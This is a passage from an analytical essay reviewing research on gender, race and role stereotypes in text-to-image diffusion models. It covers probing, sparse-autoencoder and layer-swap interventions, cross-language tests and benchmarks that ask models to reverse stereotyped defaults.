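Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, had earlier tested how gender words affect the rest of the picture. They replaced "person" or "people" in image captions with "woman" or "man", or the plural. They also added "female" or "male" to sentences about professions, such as one about an ecologist studying a forest. This gave about 73,000 sets of neutral, feminine and masculine prompts. Three early Stable Diffusion models generated images for all three prompts in each set from the same starting noise.

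A detection program then listed the objects in each picture. Objects named in the prompt appeared at similar rates for women and men in most of the datasets, but objects the prompt didn't name appeared at different rates. In Stable Diffusion 2.0's pictures for one collection of captions, 89 per cent of the detected families and 78 per cent of the detected salads came from feminine prompts, while 91 per cent of the detected baseball teams came from masculine ones.

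These totals combine many captions, but each caption had a feminine and a masculine version, so a difference in topics can't explain the gap. The researchers also ran a single caption, about a person watching balloons fall, with 1,000 seeds, and the objects in the images still differed by gender.

The layout of the pictures changed as well. On a structural similarity scale where identical pictures score 1, the neutral pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored 0.571 against the masculine versions and 0.543 against the feminine ones. Changing any word would probably lower the similarity, so the low scores alone aren't evidence of a link with gender. The gap between them suggests that the model's default picture of a person is slightly closer to its picture of a man, in layout as well as appearance.

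### Whether the link is only in the words

All of these experiments edit the prompt, which also changes what the user is asking for. The edited word can then affect several attributes separately, just as a role can. For example, captions with "angry person" may accompany news pictures of protests, while captions with "happy person" may accompany advertisements. From such pictures and captions, a model could link "angry" separately to men, middle age and White faces without learning any social category. Wei and colleagues think the training data are the most likely source of their results, but acknowledge that they haven't established the mechanism.

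Other results show how much a prompt's wording can matter. Kolors, one of the Chinese models that Wei and colleagues tested, drew women in 46.2 per cent of the pictures for the neutral English prompt but in 0.3 per cent for its Chinese translation. Wu and colleagues found that the text encoder already placed neutral prompts closer to masculine ones than to feminine ones, and concluded that the bias originates in the encoder.

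But the encoding may not explain everything. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the neutral prompts were more similar to the masculine versions than to the feminine ones, by 0.022. In version 2.0, which has a different encoder, the gap was only 0.002. Yet the gap in the structure of the finished pictures was nearly the same in both versions, at 0.027 and 0.028. Similarity scores from different encoders aren't strictly comparable, so this is only a hint that the denoiser contributes too.

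The emotion results also differ from the stereotypes in ordinary language. People tend to associate sadness and fear with women, and according to Wei and colleagues, language models trained only on text mostly do the same. The image models generated more men for both emotions. They could still have learned this from captions, which are paired with photographs, but they can't simply have copied the stereotypes found in text.

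The best reply to the objection comes from pictures made with a single, unchanged prompt. Four of Wei and colleagues' eight models drew enough Black faces for the neutral prompt to allow a comparison. Their published figures give the share of women among all the faces and among the Black faces:

| Model | Women among all faces | Women among Black faces |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX-Schnell | 36% | 23% (20 of 88) |
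| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 17% | 4% (6 of 139) |
| Qwen-Image | 13% | 9% (19 of 201) |
| Wan2.1 | 47% | 32% (64 of 200) |

In all four models, women are less common among the Black faces. Chance could explain the difference in Qwen-Image but is unlikely to explain it in the other three. Classifier errors are too rare to explain the difference. FairFace, the classifier used here, got the sex wrong for only 0.8 per cent of the generated test faces. Black women made up a tenth of the test faces, so even if every error had been a Black woman labelled as a man, FairFace would have missed only 8 per cent of the Black women.

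Sex and race also clearly depend on each other in Wan2.1's pictures, although Wei and colleagues present the model as an encouraging case because young Black women made up a larger share of its faces than of the world's population. A model can look balanced compared with the population and still link sex and race.

All the pictures in each row come from the same prompt, so a change of wording can't have produced these links. The third premise therefore holds for at least two facial attributes in some models. The portraits can't show whether it also holds for rooms, objects or activities, where the evidence still comes mainly from edited prompts.

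A model can link attributes even within one prompt without having learned a social category. If its training photographs show fewer Black women than Black men, the denoiser can reduce its error by making a male face more likely once the early steps have produced darker skin. It could do this without any internal state that stands for women or for Black people in general. Testing for such states requires intervening on the model's internals.

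## What has been found inside the models

The fourth premise is that some identifiable internal state carries the links between attributes and the model reuses it across prompts. As a picture forms, the denoiser produces thousands of numbers, called activations, at every layer and step. The simplest way to study activations is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something about the finished picture from them alone.

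A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about an attribute, but the model may not use that information. Suppose a probe predicts from one layer whether the picture will show a nurse, but does so by detecting pale blue cloth. If a researcher changes the activations the probe relies on, the scrubs may turn green while the person remains a nurse. With thousands of activations to draw on, a probe can also succeed through chance correlations. Researchers can better test whether the model uses the information by changing the activations while keeping the prompt and seed fixed.

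### Depth as the standard

The best example of both steps in an image model concerns geometry. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) asked whether an early version of Stable Diffusion represents which parts of a scene are near and which are far, even though it learned from flat pictures without depth labels. They generated 617 usable pictures, trained probes on 246 of them and tested the probes on the other 371. The labels came from two existing programs, one that outlined the main object in each picture and another that estimated the relative distance of every point.

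The Dice coefficient measures how closely the probe's outline of the object matches the program's. It is 0 when the outlines don't overlap and 1 when they are identical. The probes averaged a Dice coefficient of 0.85 at the last step. Probes trained on a copy of the network with random parameters reached 0.30 at most, so the result depends on what the model had learned. The probes could also outline the object at the second of 15 steps, when the picture still looked like noise and the outlining program found nothing in it.

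Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that good probing results don't imply causation, so they also intervened. They shifted the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, then adjusted the activations in the first five steps until the probe's output matched the shifted outline. Across 1,855 interventions, the shifted outline had a median overlap of 0.69 with the object in the new picture, compared with 0.46 for the object in the original. Similar edits to the depth map also worked, and by repeating the method they moved a motorbike across a street scene without changing the prompt.

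They suggested that later research might look for semantic aspects of a scene, such as sentiment. Social categories are harder to study this way because, unlike distance, they have no physical definition or standard format, and no program can measure how well a category such as "nurse" applies at each point in a picture.

### Thirty features for gender

In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the internal causes of apparent gender, age and race in images from Stable Diffusion and P2, a model that makes faces without a prompt. Their method, DiffLens, works at the bottleneck, the middle layer of older denoisers, where the picture is most compressed.

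A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, so changing it can have several unrelated effects. To separate them, Shi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero:

s = TopK(W_enc(h − b))

ĥ = W_dec s + b

h is the original list of activations and s is the longer one. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and the second line turns s back into ĥ, an approximation of h. Training adjusts the two matrices W and the offset b to make ĥ as close to h as possible. For P2, the longer list had 4,096 entries, of which only 32 could be active at once. This limit makes each entry, or feature, more likely to stand for one recurring pattern.

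The researchers then needed to find the features that affect gender. They trained a classifier to predict gender from the activations and gave each feature a score:

S_i = (s_i − s′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(s′ + α(s − s′)) / ∂s_i dα

F is the classifier's probability for a label such as "male", and s′ is a baseline such as all zeros. The integral measures how sensitive F is to feature i as all the features rise together from the baseline to their actual values. Shi and colleagues summed these scores over 1,000 generated images and kept the 30 features with the highest totals. To intervene, they multiplied those features by a fixed factor, about 1.4 or 1.5 for gender, and passed only the resulting difference back to the denoiser. Errors in the autoencoder's approximation therefore had little effect on the picture.

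Shi and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion on faces of doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists. The average distance from an even gender split fell from 0.564 to 0.046, which means the majority's share fell from about 90 per cent to about 53. The distance for age fell by a similar amount, but the distance for race fell only from 0.558 to 0.401. The researchers acknowledge that some racial features were hard to identify precisely.

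In P2, the result depended on which features the researchers edited. The unedited model was 0.226 from an even gender split, and DiffLens reduced this distance to 0.002 by editing the features with the highest scores. Editing the most active features instead raised it to 0.303. The ten highest-scoring features worked about as well as all thirty. This is good evidence that a small, specific set of internal features can control the apparent gender of a face.

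The researchers inspected the edited pictures and found separate features for short hair, moustaches and a head turned to the side. The head-turn feature affected both age and gender, which they link to how often that pose appears in pictures of older men. They describe gender as a "human-defined compound concept" that may relate to several features. In their examples, changing a person's apparent gender left the smile, glasses and background much the same.

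These results fit the description "isolated visual markers" rather well, although Ding and colleagues thought it less apt than "social ontology". At this layer, gender looks like a set of separate features for hair, facial hair and pose, which a researcher can adjust one at a time. But sparse autoencoders tend to produce small, reusable features, so they might split a more general representation of gender into several parts. DiffLens also examined only one layer, and only pictures of faces, which show little of a person's clothes or surroundings.

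### Swapping one layer between two prompts

Newer denoisers have no such bottleneck. In their *FAIRFLOW* study of FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, Chen and colleagues searched the layers one at a time. They used pairs of prompts with the same occupation but a different gender or race, such as "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", and generated both images from the same seed. They then ran the first prompt again, replacing one layer's output with that layer's output for the second prompt. They replaced only the part of the output that represents the picture, during the first 30 per cent of the generation's time scale.

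The score for layer l measures how closely the altered picture resembles the second one:

C(l) = 1 − LPIPS(altered picture, second picture)

LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, so a high score means changing this one layer brought the picture close to the result for the other prompt. In FLUX.1-dev, the scores had clear peaks at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54. The peaks in Stable Diffusion 3 were less distinct, and the researchers selected layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22. They call the selected layers "semantic binding hubs".

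To work out what these layers do, they examined attention, the mechanism by which each part of a picture draws information from its other parts and from the words:

- In the early hubs (layer 2 in FLUX.1-dev, 0 and 1 in Stable Diffusion 3), each part draws on the whole picture, which suggests that these layers establish the rough layout.
- In the middle (layers 18 and 3 respectively), the picture draws most strongly on the word for gender or race.
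- In the late hubs (layer 54, and from layer 19 onwards), attention spreads across the picture again, which would distribute the added information.

This division of labour is plausible, but attention maps only show where information could flow, not what would happen if a researcher blocked it. Layer 26 of FLUX.1-dev, for example, has a high score in the swapping experiment but little attention activity. Chen and colleagues can only suggest that the information there passes through a different kind of calculation.

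The layer swap is an intervention on the model, but it has two weaknesses as a test for stereotypes. Both prompts specify the gender or race, so the experiment traces how the model follows an instruction to draw a woman, which may differ from how it settles on a man when the prompt is only "a doctor". The score also compares entire pictures. If the two prompts produce different lighting, a layer that controls lighting will score well even if it has nothing to do with gender.

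Chen and colleagues next intervened on prompts that left gender and race open, such as "a photo of a face of a carpenter". For each attribute, they learned a direction, a fixed list of numbers to add to the picture's activations at each hub. Training adjusted the directions so that pictures for one prompt in a pair became more like pictures for the other. The fairness score is 1 when all groups are equally common and 0 when only one appears. For Stable Diffusion 3, the results were:

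| Intervention | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.176 |
| Unprocessed difference between paired prompts | 0.090 | 0.183 |
| Learned directions, random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 |
| Learned directions, hub layers | 0.597 | 0.656 |

The researchers used 30 occupations to find the hubs and learn the directions, then tested them on 100 others. The same directions therefore work for many occupations, which meets one requirement of the fourth premise. But random layers gave about two-thirds as much improvement as the hubs, so influence over gender and race is much less concentrated than the word "hub" suggests.

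If the model had a clean internal state for gender, subtracting the activations for "a male doctor" from those for "a female doctor" should give a fair estimate of it, but this unprocessed difference did not work. Chen and colleagues suspect that such differences also include changes in background and lighting. The difference may also have been too weak to have much effect. The directions that did work were trained to produce the desired result. They show that a researcher can push the model towards drawing women, but not that the model uses the same directions when it draws a doctor as a man.

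Chen and colleagues studied stereotypes more directly by tracking how Stable Diffusion 3's representation of the words changes alongside the picture. They compared a prompt that named only an occupation with two other versions, one that added the stereotypical gender or race and one that added the opposite. The representation of the occupation-only prompt soon moved closer to that of the stereotypical version. When the researchers steered only the picture, the representation of the words moved towards the opposite version. The half-formed picture therefore affects how the model represents the prompt, so the stereotype can't depend only on what the text encoder supplied at the start.

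### Social judgments in CLIP

The text encoder may still introduce some of these links. *LightFair* (2025) found that the text encoder in Stable Diffusion introduces bias and that the denoiser amplifies it. Using a less biased text encoder made the pictures less biased.

Stable Diffusion's early versions use the text half of CLIP, whose other half encodes pictures. CLIP learned to give a picture and a fitting caption similar encodings, so researchers can measure which faces it places near which words. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) did this with 18,000 artificial faces in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*. Other researchers had generated the faces from 100 starting points, making six versions of each to cover every combination of two genders and three races, and had then varied age, smiling, lighting and pose separately. Hausladen and colleagues could therefore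 compare faces that differed in only one attribute.

Researchers used CLIP to measure the similarity between images of faces and phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person", with words that psychologists use to study judgments of warmth, competence and other traits. They then subtracted each face's similarity to a neutral phrase, such as "a photo of a person", because CLIP matched the neutral phrase best with Asian women and worst with Black men.

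Smiling changed the results more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age did. The largest differences were between individual faces within the same demographic group. Smiling faces were generally closer to positive words, but the size of the effect depended on gender and race. Frowning Black women were the furthest of any group from words for competence, and Black women with the broadest smiles were the closest.

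A system that added a fixed amount for each of gender, race and smiling couldn't produce that reversal. CLIP's encodings therefore connect the attributes in a way that DiffLens's separate features don't, which gives some support to the idea of social structure. But the researchers tested one version of CLIP, and measuring similarity between encodings is closer to a probe than to an intervention. They also relied on CLIP's image encoder, whereas Stable Diffusion receives its prompts through the text encoder. These similarities alone don't show that Stable Diffusion will draw a competent woman with a smile.

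### One variable for a role

A social result comparable to the depth experiment would be finding a single internal variable for a role, such as nurse. With the prompt "a person" and a fixed seed, raising this variable would change the face, clothes, room and expression together, towards what the model usually draws for a nurse. A change of the same size in a random direction would not have this effect. Holding the variable fixed while changing the prompt from "a person" to "a nurse" should prevent much of the usual change in the image.

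The variable would have to be much smaller than a whole layer. Replacing a layer's output for "a judge" with its output for "a nurse" might make scrubs, a ward and a smile appear together, but that would prove little, because the layer's output contains the entire half-formed picture.

A single direction might still be only a sum of directions for separate visual features. For example, adding the directions for scrubs, a hospital ward and a smile gives one direction that changes all three. If the direction is such a sum, a researcher could remove the ward part at the same layer and keep the rest. If it is instead a shared variable that later layers use to work out both the clothes and the room, editing it would change both, though an edit at a later layer could change the clothes alone.

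A shared variable should also account for links among pictures made from one prompt. If v is the variable that connects attributes a and b, the connection should disappear once v is fixed:

P(a, b | prompt, v) = P(a | prompt, v) × P(b | prompt, v)

This is the earlier definition of isolated features with v added to the conditions. Wan2.1 is a possible starting point, because sex and race were linked in the portraits it made from a single neutral prompt. A researcher could look for a state that explains that link, then test whether the same state also connects people with clothes and rooms.

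Most existing interventions were designed for purposes other than finding a social ontology. Researchers who want to reduce gender bias prefer a method that changes gender and leaves everything else alone. Shi and colleagues, for instance, count similarity to the original picture as a mark of success. A variable that changed clothes and rooms along with gender would score badly on this measure, even if it were what someone looking for a social ontology hoped to find. The separable features in these studies are real, but the researchers' goals made them most likely to find features of this kind.

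### The house behind the successful man

The unwanted side effects of reducing a model's bias can be useful evidence of what it has learned. In *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied two earlier methods for reducing racial bias to Stable Diffusion's pictures of "face of successful man with his house". One method edits the model's parameters, and the other adds a fixed vector at the bottleneck. Both produced more Black and Indian men, but they also changed the material and style of the houses, in some cases making them look poor or run-down, even though the prompt and seed stayed the same.

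An internal edit aimed at race also changed signs of wealth, which is close to what a shared variable for the two would produce. But the houses are selected examples, and Park and colleagues don't count how often an edit made the house look poorer. Both methods make broad edits, so they may have changed the house directly, even if the model has no internal link from race to wealth.

Park and colleagues then showed that a more precise edit can change the person while leaving the setting largely intact. Their method, Entanglement-Free Attention, strengthens the chosen race or gender in the parts of the picture that show a person. They tested it on 36 occupations with suitable backgrounds, such as a carpenter in a workshop. Racial imbalance fell from 0.55 to 0.06, on a scale from 0 (an even mix) to 1 (a single group). The new pictures had an average similarity of 0.958 to the originals, where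 1 means identical encodings, compared with 0.58 to 0.84 for four earlier methods.

Some of this separation came from the training, which used masks that marked where the people were. But a version for gender trained without the masks still preserved the background better than any of the earlier methods. Race and gender can therefore change without the surroundings changing. The model could still have a shared variable that normally coordinates a face with the room, since a late or local edit could change the face without affecting that variable.

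### A graph of concepts

*Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (Mansi, Kori and Leofante, 2026) is the closest test of shared structure so far. The researchers claim to edit the "internal concept ontology" of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which they represent as two graphs, one for the text encoder and one for the denoiser. Each point in a graph stands for a phrase, such as "nurse", "female nurse" or "male nurse". In the text encoder's graph, the strength of the link between two phrases is the similarity of their encodings. For the denoiser's graph, the researchers calculated which parameters most affect how well a picture matches each phrase, and used the overlap between two phrases' parameters as the strength of their link.

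In the original text encoder, "nurse" was closer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse". Mansi and colleagues trained the text encoder and then the denoiser to make "nurse" equally close to both. Across the four occupations used to test DiffLens, the distance from an even gender split fell from 0.564 to 0.032. When they changed only the text encoder, some pictures no longer made sense until they adjusted the denoiser to match. The association between nurses and women therefore seems to involve both parts, and each part depends on how the other represents it.

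Editing one concept can also affect related ones. In an experiment on removing nudity, researchers moved two sexual phrases closer to "nudity" in the graphs. Four related, unedited phrases moved closer too, by 0.15 to 0.22 in the denoiser's graph. But related phrases share parameters, so retraining one would probably move others in almost any neural network. Showing that the effect follows meaningful categories would require comparing related phrases with unrelated ones that are equally close in the graph.

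The graphs are also much simpler than an ontology in the computing sense. The researchers choose the phrases, and each link is a single number, the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish "a nurse is a health worker" from "a nurse works with a doctor". The occupation tests used only prompts for faces and measured gender, age and race, so they can't show whether a uniform, a ward or an expression changes along with the person. Since every point in the graph is a phrase, a strong link between two points may reflect how people use the words rather than a category the model applies to people.

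## Social categories or associations with words

The fifth premise is true only if a model tracks social categories as well as the words for them. Three kinds of test can provide evidence of this: rewording a prompt without changing its meaning, moving the person into a new scene, and asking for somebody who looks nothing like the default. Researchers have run versions of all three, mostly to measure bias.

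### One meaning in fourteen languages

Translating a prompt changes its words but keeps its meaning, so a model that responded only to meaning would make similar pictures of a German person whether the request was in Finnish or English. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, measured how far seven models fall short of this. The title stands for "Surface-over-Semantics", their name for a model's tendency to follow the language or script of a prompt rather than what it describes. They combined 171 cultural identities with three sentence templates and the words "person", "woman" and "man", and native speakers translated the resulting 1,539 English prompts into 13 other languages. Each model made one picture for each prompt in each language, about 150,000 in all.

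The measure compares pictures only with other pictures. CLIP turns each one into a list of numbers, e. For every culture c, the researchers averaged the lists for all pictures meant to show that culture, in any language and from any model. They did the same for every language l, whatever culture the prompt named. The score of a picture is

SoS = cos(sem_c, e) − cos(sur_l, e)

where sem_c is the average for the culture and sur_l the average for the language. If a Finnish prompt asks for a German person, a positive score means that the result looks more like other pictures of Germans, and a negative score means that it looks more like other pictures from Finnish prompts. As a check, three people from Germany, India and China judged which culture 450 of the pictures showed. The score agreed with the majority 74 per cent of the time.

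Six of the seven models had negative average scores, from −0.007 for Kandinsky 3 to −0.048 for Stable Diffusion XL. The exception was AltDiffusion, at 0.05. Holtermann and colleagues also report that every model except AltDiffusion has a "strong" surface tendency in at least two languages, but this is weaker evidence than the negative averages. A tendency counts as strong when a model's median score for a language falls in the lowest quarter of all 98 combinations of model and language, so a quarter of the combinations must count as strong, however small the effect is. If these were spread evenly, each model would have three or four.

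A negative score can have two different causes. Sometimes the prompt's language brings in a stereotype. Chinese prompts led FLUX.1-dev to produce 62 per cent of the items on a published list of visual stereotypes about Chinese people, and more than 68 per cent of one Stable Diffusion model's pictures from Finnish prompts contained trees. In other cases the model apparently couldn't process the prompt. Kandinsky 3 produced butterflies and dreamlike scenes from prompts in Hindi, Arabic, Korean and several other languages. These pictures resemble each other, so they score as following the language, even though butterflies have no particular connection to Korean.

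Most of these models learned mainly from English captions, so their failures in other languages are weak evidence about what they learned in English. AltDiffusion is a fairer test because its developers built it for several languages. Its pictures mostly matched the meaning of the prompt, except in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which its training did not explicitly cover. So where the text encoder has learned the language, a model's picture of a German person needn't depend on one particular word. This is the study's best support for the fifth premise, though it concerns nationalities and not social roles.

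For two models, the researchers also made pictures from the text encoder's unfinished output, taken after every fourth layer. The scores fell in the later layers, whereas they should have risen if the encoder gradually turned words into a meaning independent of language. Kandinsky 3 was a partial exception. From layer 20 onwards, its scores for the European languages moved back towards neutral, while those for most Asian languages moved further away. Holtermann and colleagues suggest that an encoder with too little exposure to a language falls back on surface cues, which could explain this split. The near-zero scores of the early layers may only mean that the pictures show neither a culture nor a language, since unfinished encodings often give pictures that look like abstract noise.

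Even changing a single letter in a prompt can have a similar effect. Holtermann and colleagues describe earlier work by Struppek and colleagues, who replaced one letter with a look-alike from another script, much like swapping a Latin "o" for a Cyrillic one. The pictures could then show cultural elements tied to that script. The prompt's meaning is the same, so the association must belong to the character itself. This is a clear case of a link to wording without any category behind it, but it doesn't show that the models have only such links.

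Current systems may do better than the models in Holtermann and colleagues' study, the newest of which dates from 2024. Lens, for example, follows prompts in languages absent from its training captions.

### A nurse in the supermarket

*ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with prompts for 92 occupations in three conditions: the occupation alone, the occupation with a related place and activity, and the occupation with an unrelated place and activity, such as an activity in a supermarket or a park. GPT-5-mini labelled the 66,240 pictures on 30 attributes.

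The apparent sex of the people hardly changed. In every model, about 99 per cent of the nurses were women, and the share differed by at most five percentage points between the conditions. At least 94 per cent of the mechanics were men. Clothing varied more, with doctors wearing coats in 31 to 50 per cent of the pictures, depending on the model. That share stayed steady across the conditions in only two of the four models.

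These results show that the defaults are robust, which matters for the first premise. They are less informative about the fifth, because the prompt contains the word "nurse" whether the scene is a ward or a supermarket. A simple association between that word and women would produce the same default in both scenes, as would a social category.

Kolli and colleagues also varied the wording and report that 93.3 per cent of the links between a role and a label were stable. The new wordings kept the name of the role, so they don't remove the problem. The statistics are also weak, because a link counted as stable if a chi-square test found no significant difference between wordings, and the average label appeared in only 1.2 per cent of the pictures. With ten pictures per wording, such a label turns up about once in eight wordings, which is too rare for any test to detect a change. Labels for camera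 framing and focus appeared in 23.5 per cent of the pictures, and only 64.9 per cent of their links counted as stable.

The most surprising result in the study is that unrelated scenes made the attributes more concentrated. Kolli and colleagues measure concentration as

BI = 1 − H / log|Y|

where H is the entropy of an attribute, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and |Y| is the number of possible labels. The value is 0 when all labels are equally common and 1 when every picture has the same label. With all the occupations pooled, the average rose from 0.452 for bare prompts to 0.499 for unrelated scenes. But when the researchers calculated it for each occupation separately and then averaged, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694. They conclude that an unrelated scene pulls different occupations towards a shared default and doesn't sharpen the picture of any one of them.

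Subtracting the pooled figure from the separate one gives something useful for the question of categories. If every occupation has the same number of pictures, then

BI_separate − BI_pooled = I(occupation; attribute) / log|Y|

where I is the mutual information, the measure of dependence used above for librarians and smiles. It fell from about 0.27 to about 0.20, so in an unrelated scene the occupation gives roughly a quarter less information about the rest of the picture. (Small samples inflate both values, so the proportional fall may be larger.) A nurse in a supermarket looks less like a typical nurse than a nurse with no stated surroundings does. Somebody who understood the job would probably draw her that way too, since nurses don't usually shop in uniform. The models therefore adapt more than the headline result suggests, although they almost never change the nurse's sex.

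### Photographs, storyboards and comics

A model that has learned a social category should also apply it when the image format changes. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min et al., 2026) tested six models with 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean. Each prompt describes two people without saying which of them has a certain trait or causes a certain outcome. In one, either a truck driver or an optometrist fails to help with an event. The models drew each situation as a photograph, a storyboard and a four-panel comic. The researchers judged by hand whether each result assigned the trait according to the stereotype, against it, or not at all.

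In the four proprietary models, 25.9 per cent of the photographs followed the stereotype. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. Park and colleagues conclude that narrative formats amplify stereotypes. But their figures for neutral pictures, averaged over the four models and two languages, make it possible to work out the remaining share, which went against the stereotype:

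| Format | With the stereotype (%) | Against it (%) | Neutral (%) | Stereotypical share of the non-neutral pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 25.9 | 11.6 | 62.5 | 69 |
| Storyboard | 35.5 | 26.7 | 37.8 | 57 |
| Comic | 44.1 | 37.6 | 18.3 | 54 |

More than three times as many comics as photographs reversed the stereotype. A comic needs a plot, so one character has to fail, whereas a photograph can show two people side by side. Comics that assigned the trait to one character were only slightly more likely to follow the stereotype than to reverse it. More of the comics were therefore biased because the model had to choose who had the trait, but its choices were more even than in the photographs. Some of this evenness may be deliberate, since a few comics included messages such as a reminder that people of every body shape eat vegetables.

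The visual vocabulary carried over between formats. For example, creative people had colourful clothes, laptops and light bulbs in all three. The comics and storyboards also gave reasons for characters' behaviour. When the truck driver failed to help, he looked confused or incompetent, but the optometrist was just too busy. A blind person depended on others for practical help, while a female nurse relied on a man emotionally. These are selected examples without counts, but an excuse that depends on someone's status is much closer to what "social ontology" suggests than a uniform is. However, a language model may have written the plot before the image model drew anything.

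The two open models, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion XL, gave neutral pictures 93.6 per cent of the time. Park and colleagues attribute this to poor prompt following. If a model can't draw both people as described, its pictures can't show a stereotype about them either, so this kind of test makes the model look fair.

### Asking for the opposite

The most direct test is to ask a model for a combination that contradicts its default. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes stereotypes from two collections made for testing language models and uses three prompts for each. The first leaves an attribute open ("a mover helping with relocation"), the second adds the stereotypical attribute ("a man mover"), and the third adds its opposite ("a woman mover"). The benchmark keeps only the 1,831 of 4,705 sets in which Qwen-Image's pictures for the open prompt leaned towards the stereotype,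 so its results don't describe prompts in general.

Qwen-Image made three pictures per prompt. For the open prompts, 52 per cent showed the stereotype and 5 per cent the opposite. Explicit requests for the stereotype succeeded 72 per cent of the time, and requests for the opposite 48 per cent. Dai and colleagues then compared scenes in which none of the three open pictures showed the stereotype with scenes in which all three did:

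| Result on Qwen-Image | No default | Strong default |
|---|---|---|
| Request for the stereotype succeeds | about 38% | 97% |
| Request for the opposite succeeds | about 38% | 54% |
| Request for the opposite gives the stereotype | 2.8% | 31% |

When Qwen-Image fails to draw the opposite of a strong default, it usually draws the stereotype rather than something unclear. When prompted with "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man in every picture the researchers sampled. The gap between the two kinds of request reappeared with new random seeds and when a second model labelled the pictures.

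A default and an unrelated, general weakness in following prompts could together produce all the results in the table. This is a simpler explanation than a deeply learned category that overrides the user's words. Qwen-Image might lose the added word 31 per cent of the time, whatever the word is, and then draw the scene as if the word weren't there. With a strong default, 31 per cent of requests for the opposite would then produce the stereotype. With no default, losing the word would produce a picture that shows neither attribute. A request for the stereotype would succeed even when the model lost the word, because it would have drawn the stereotype anyway.

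Two other findings support that account. Stable Diffusion 3 follows prompts less well than Qwen-Image (it matched 78 per cent of the open prompts, against 88 per cent), and it draws the stereotype more often when asked for the opposite. In the scenes where its defaults were strongest, 48 per cent of its pictures showed the stereotype when the prompt asked for the opposite. In Wei and colleagues' portraits, nearly all the angry faces were men by default, but the models reliably drew angry women on request, so a strong default can be easy to override. A portrait contains little besides the face, so the model has less to get wrong than in a scene with a mover, boxes and a van.

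The simple account could still be wrong, because the model might lose a word more often when that word contradicts the default. Scenes with a balanced default would show whether it does. If half of a model's librarians are women by default and the model loses the word "woman" 31 per cent of the time, then under the simple account about 15 per cent of its pictures for "a woman librarian" should show a man. A much lower rate would mean that the model loses the word mainly when it contradicts a stereotype.

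Testing better models would also help. GPT Image 2 matched 99.6 per cent of the open prompts in Dai and colleagues' benchmark, yet its pictures had the highest average stereotype score of the four models tested, 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5. Stereotyped defaults evidently don't disappear when a model gets better at following prompts. But Dai and colleagues sent the explicit requests only to Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3. If GPT Image 2 drew women movers whenever asked, Qwen-Image's failures would look like trouble combining concepts.

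Dai and colleagues also tried to weaken the defaults by adding a direction to Qwen-Image's encoded prompt. The direction was the encoding of a text with the opposite attribute minus the encoding of one with the stereotype. A combined score for fairness and accuracy rose from 27.4 to as much as 36.9 out of 100 when they built the direction from the prompt's own stereotype, but never rose when they used the most similar stereotype from another prompt. The borrowed stereotype concerned the same pair of attributes in only 4 per cent of cases. For an army commander, the prompt's own contrast was between intimidating and kind, while the borrowed one was between smart and scruffy clothes. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model stores each stereotype separately, with no shared categories. A fair test would take the man-to-woman direction from one scene and apply it to another that needs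 the same change. Chen and colleagues' directions for gender did work for new occupations.

### Black doctors and white children

The best-known attempt at a reversed scene dates from 2023, when the social scientist Arsenii Alenichev and colleagues tried to invert the familiar picture of a white doctor saving Black children. They asked the image generator Midjourney (version 5.1, according to Oxford's Ethox Centre) for scenes such as Black African doctors caring for sick white children. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the children were nearly always Black, and that the doctors were white in 22 of more than 350 pictures. Alenichev stressed that this was not a rigorous study.

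The results don't fit the white saviour stereotype especially well, since doctors were white in about 6 per cent of the pictures. The pictures usually showed a Black doctor with Black children. Image models often attach a description to the wrong thing. Asked for a red cube and a blue ball, a model may make both of them red, and "Black African" could have spread from the doctors to the children in the same way. Essence, drawing on the same reporting, adds that the program readily produced Black African doctors or suffering white children when the team asked for only one of them, as one would expect if the difficulty lay in the combination.

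Learned associations probably also contributed. The team also asked for pictures of HIV patients receiving care, and 148 of the 150 patients were Black. A useful control would have been the same prompt with white doctors and Black children. If that had worked nearly every time, confusion over which adjective goes with which noun couldn't explain the failures on its own.

Nobody seems to have repeated the test systematically on current systems. The latest report, in Sadki's *Artificial intelligence, real racism* (2026), is a second-hand account of Midjourney experiments that Alenichev presented at a panel in February 2026. A complex prompt eventually produced the reversed scene, but over further rounds of revision the doctor turned white and the children Black. Sadki concludes that the system can't imagine reversed power relations, although by this account it had just drawn them. The drift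 is still informative, because repeated revision can make a weak tendency look strong. If each round had a one in ten chance of restoring the default, and the default then stayed, about two thirds of the pictures would have reverted after ten rounds.

*What If AI Carried Her Imagination?* (2026) describes a weekend programme for Black girls in which participants used an AI image tool. One girl asked for "darker skin" more than six times without success, and got what she wanted only after changing her wording, for example by asking for the character to look African American. The two phrases describe overlapping appearances, but only one worked, which suggests that the tool relied more on associations with particular words than on a concept of skin tone. Another girl asked for a full-body view of her character and got a white girl again. These are single cases, and the chatbot may have altered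 the requests before they reached the image model.

### New scenes for success and power

Most of these tests change one attribute. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues also tried changing the whole scene. Their survey of values had found that FLUX.2 drew a successful person as a suited man at a desk. For the 20 values whose pictures varied least, they had a language model write 20 scenes each, using settings and groupings that were underrepresented in the image models' pictures. One scene for success described people of different ages celebrating together at home.

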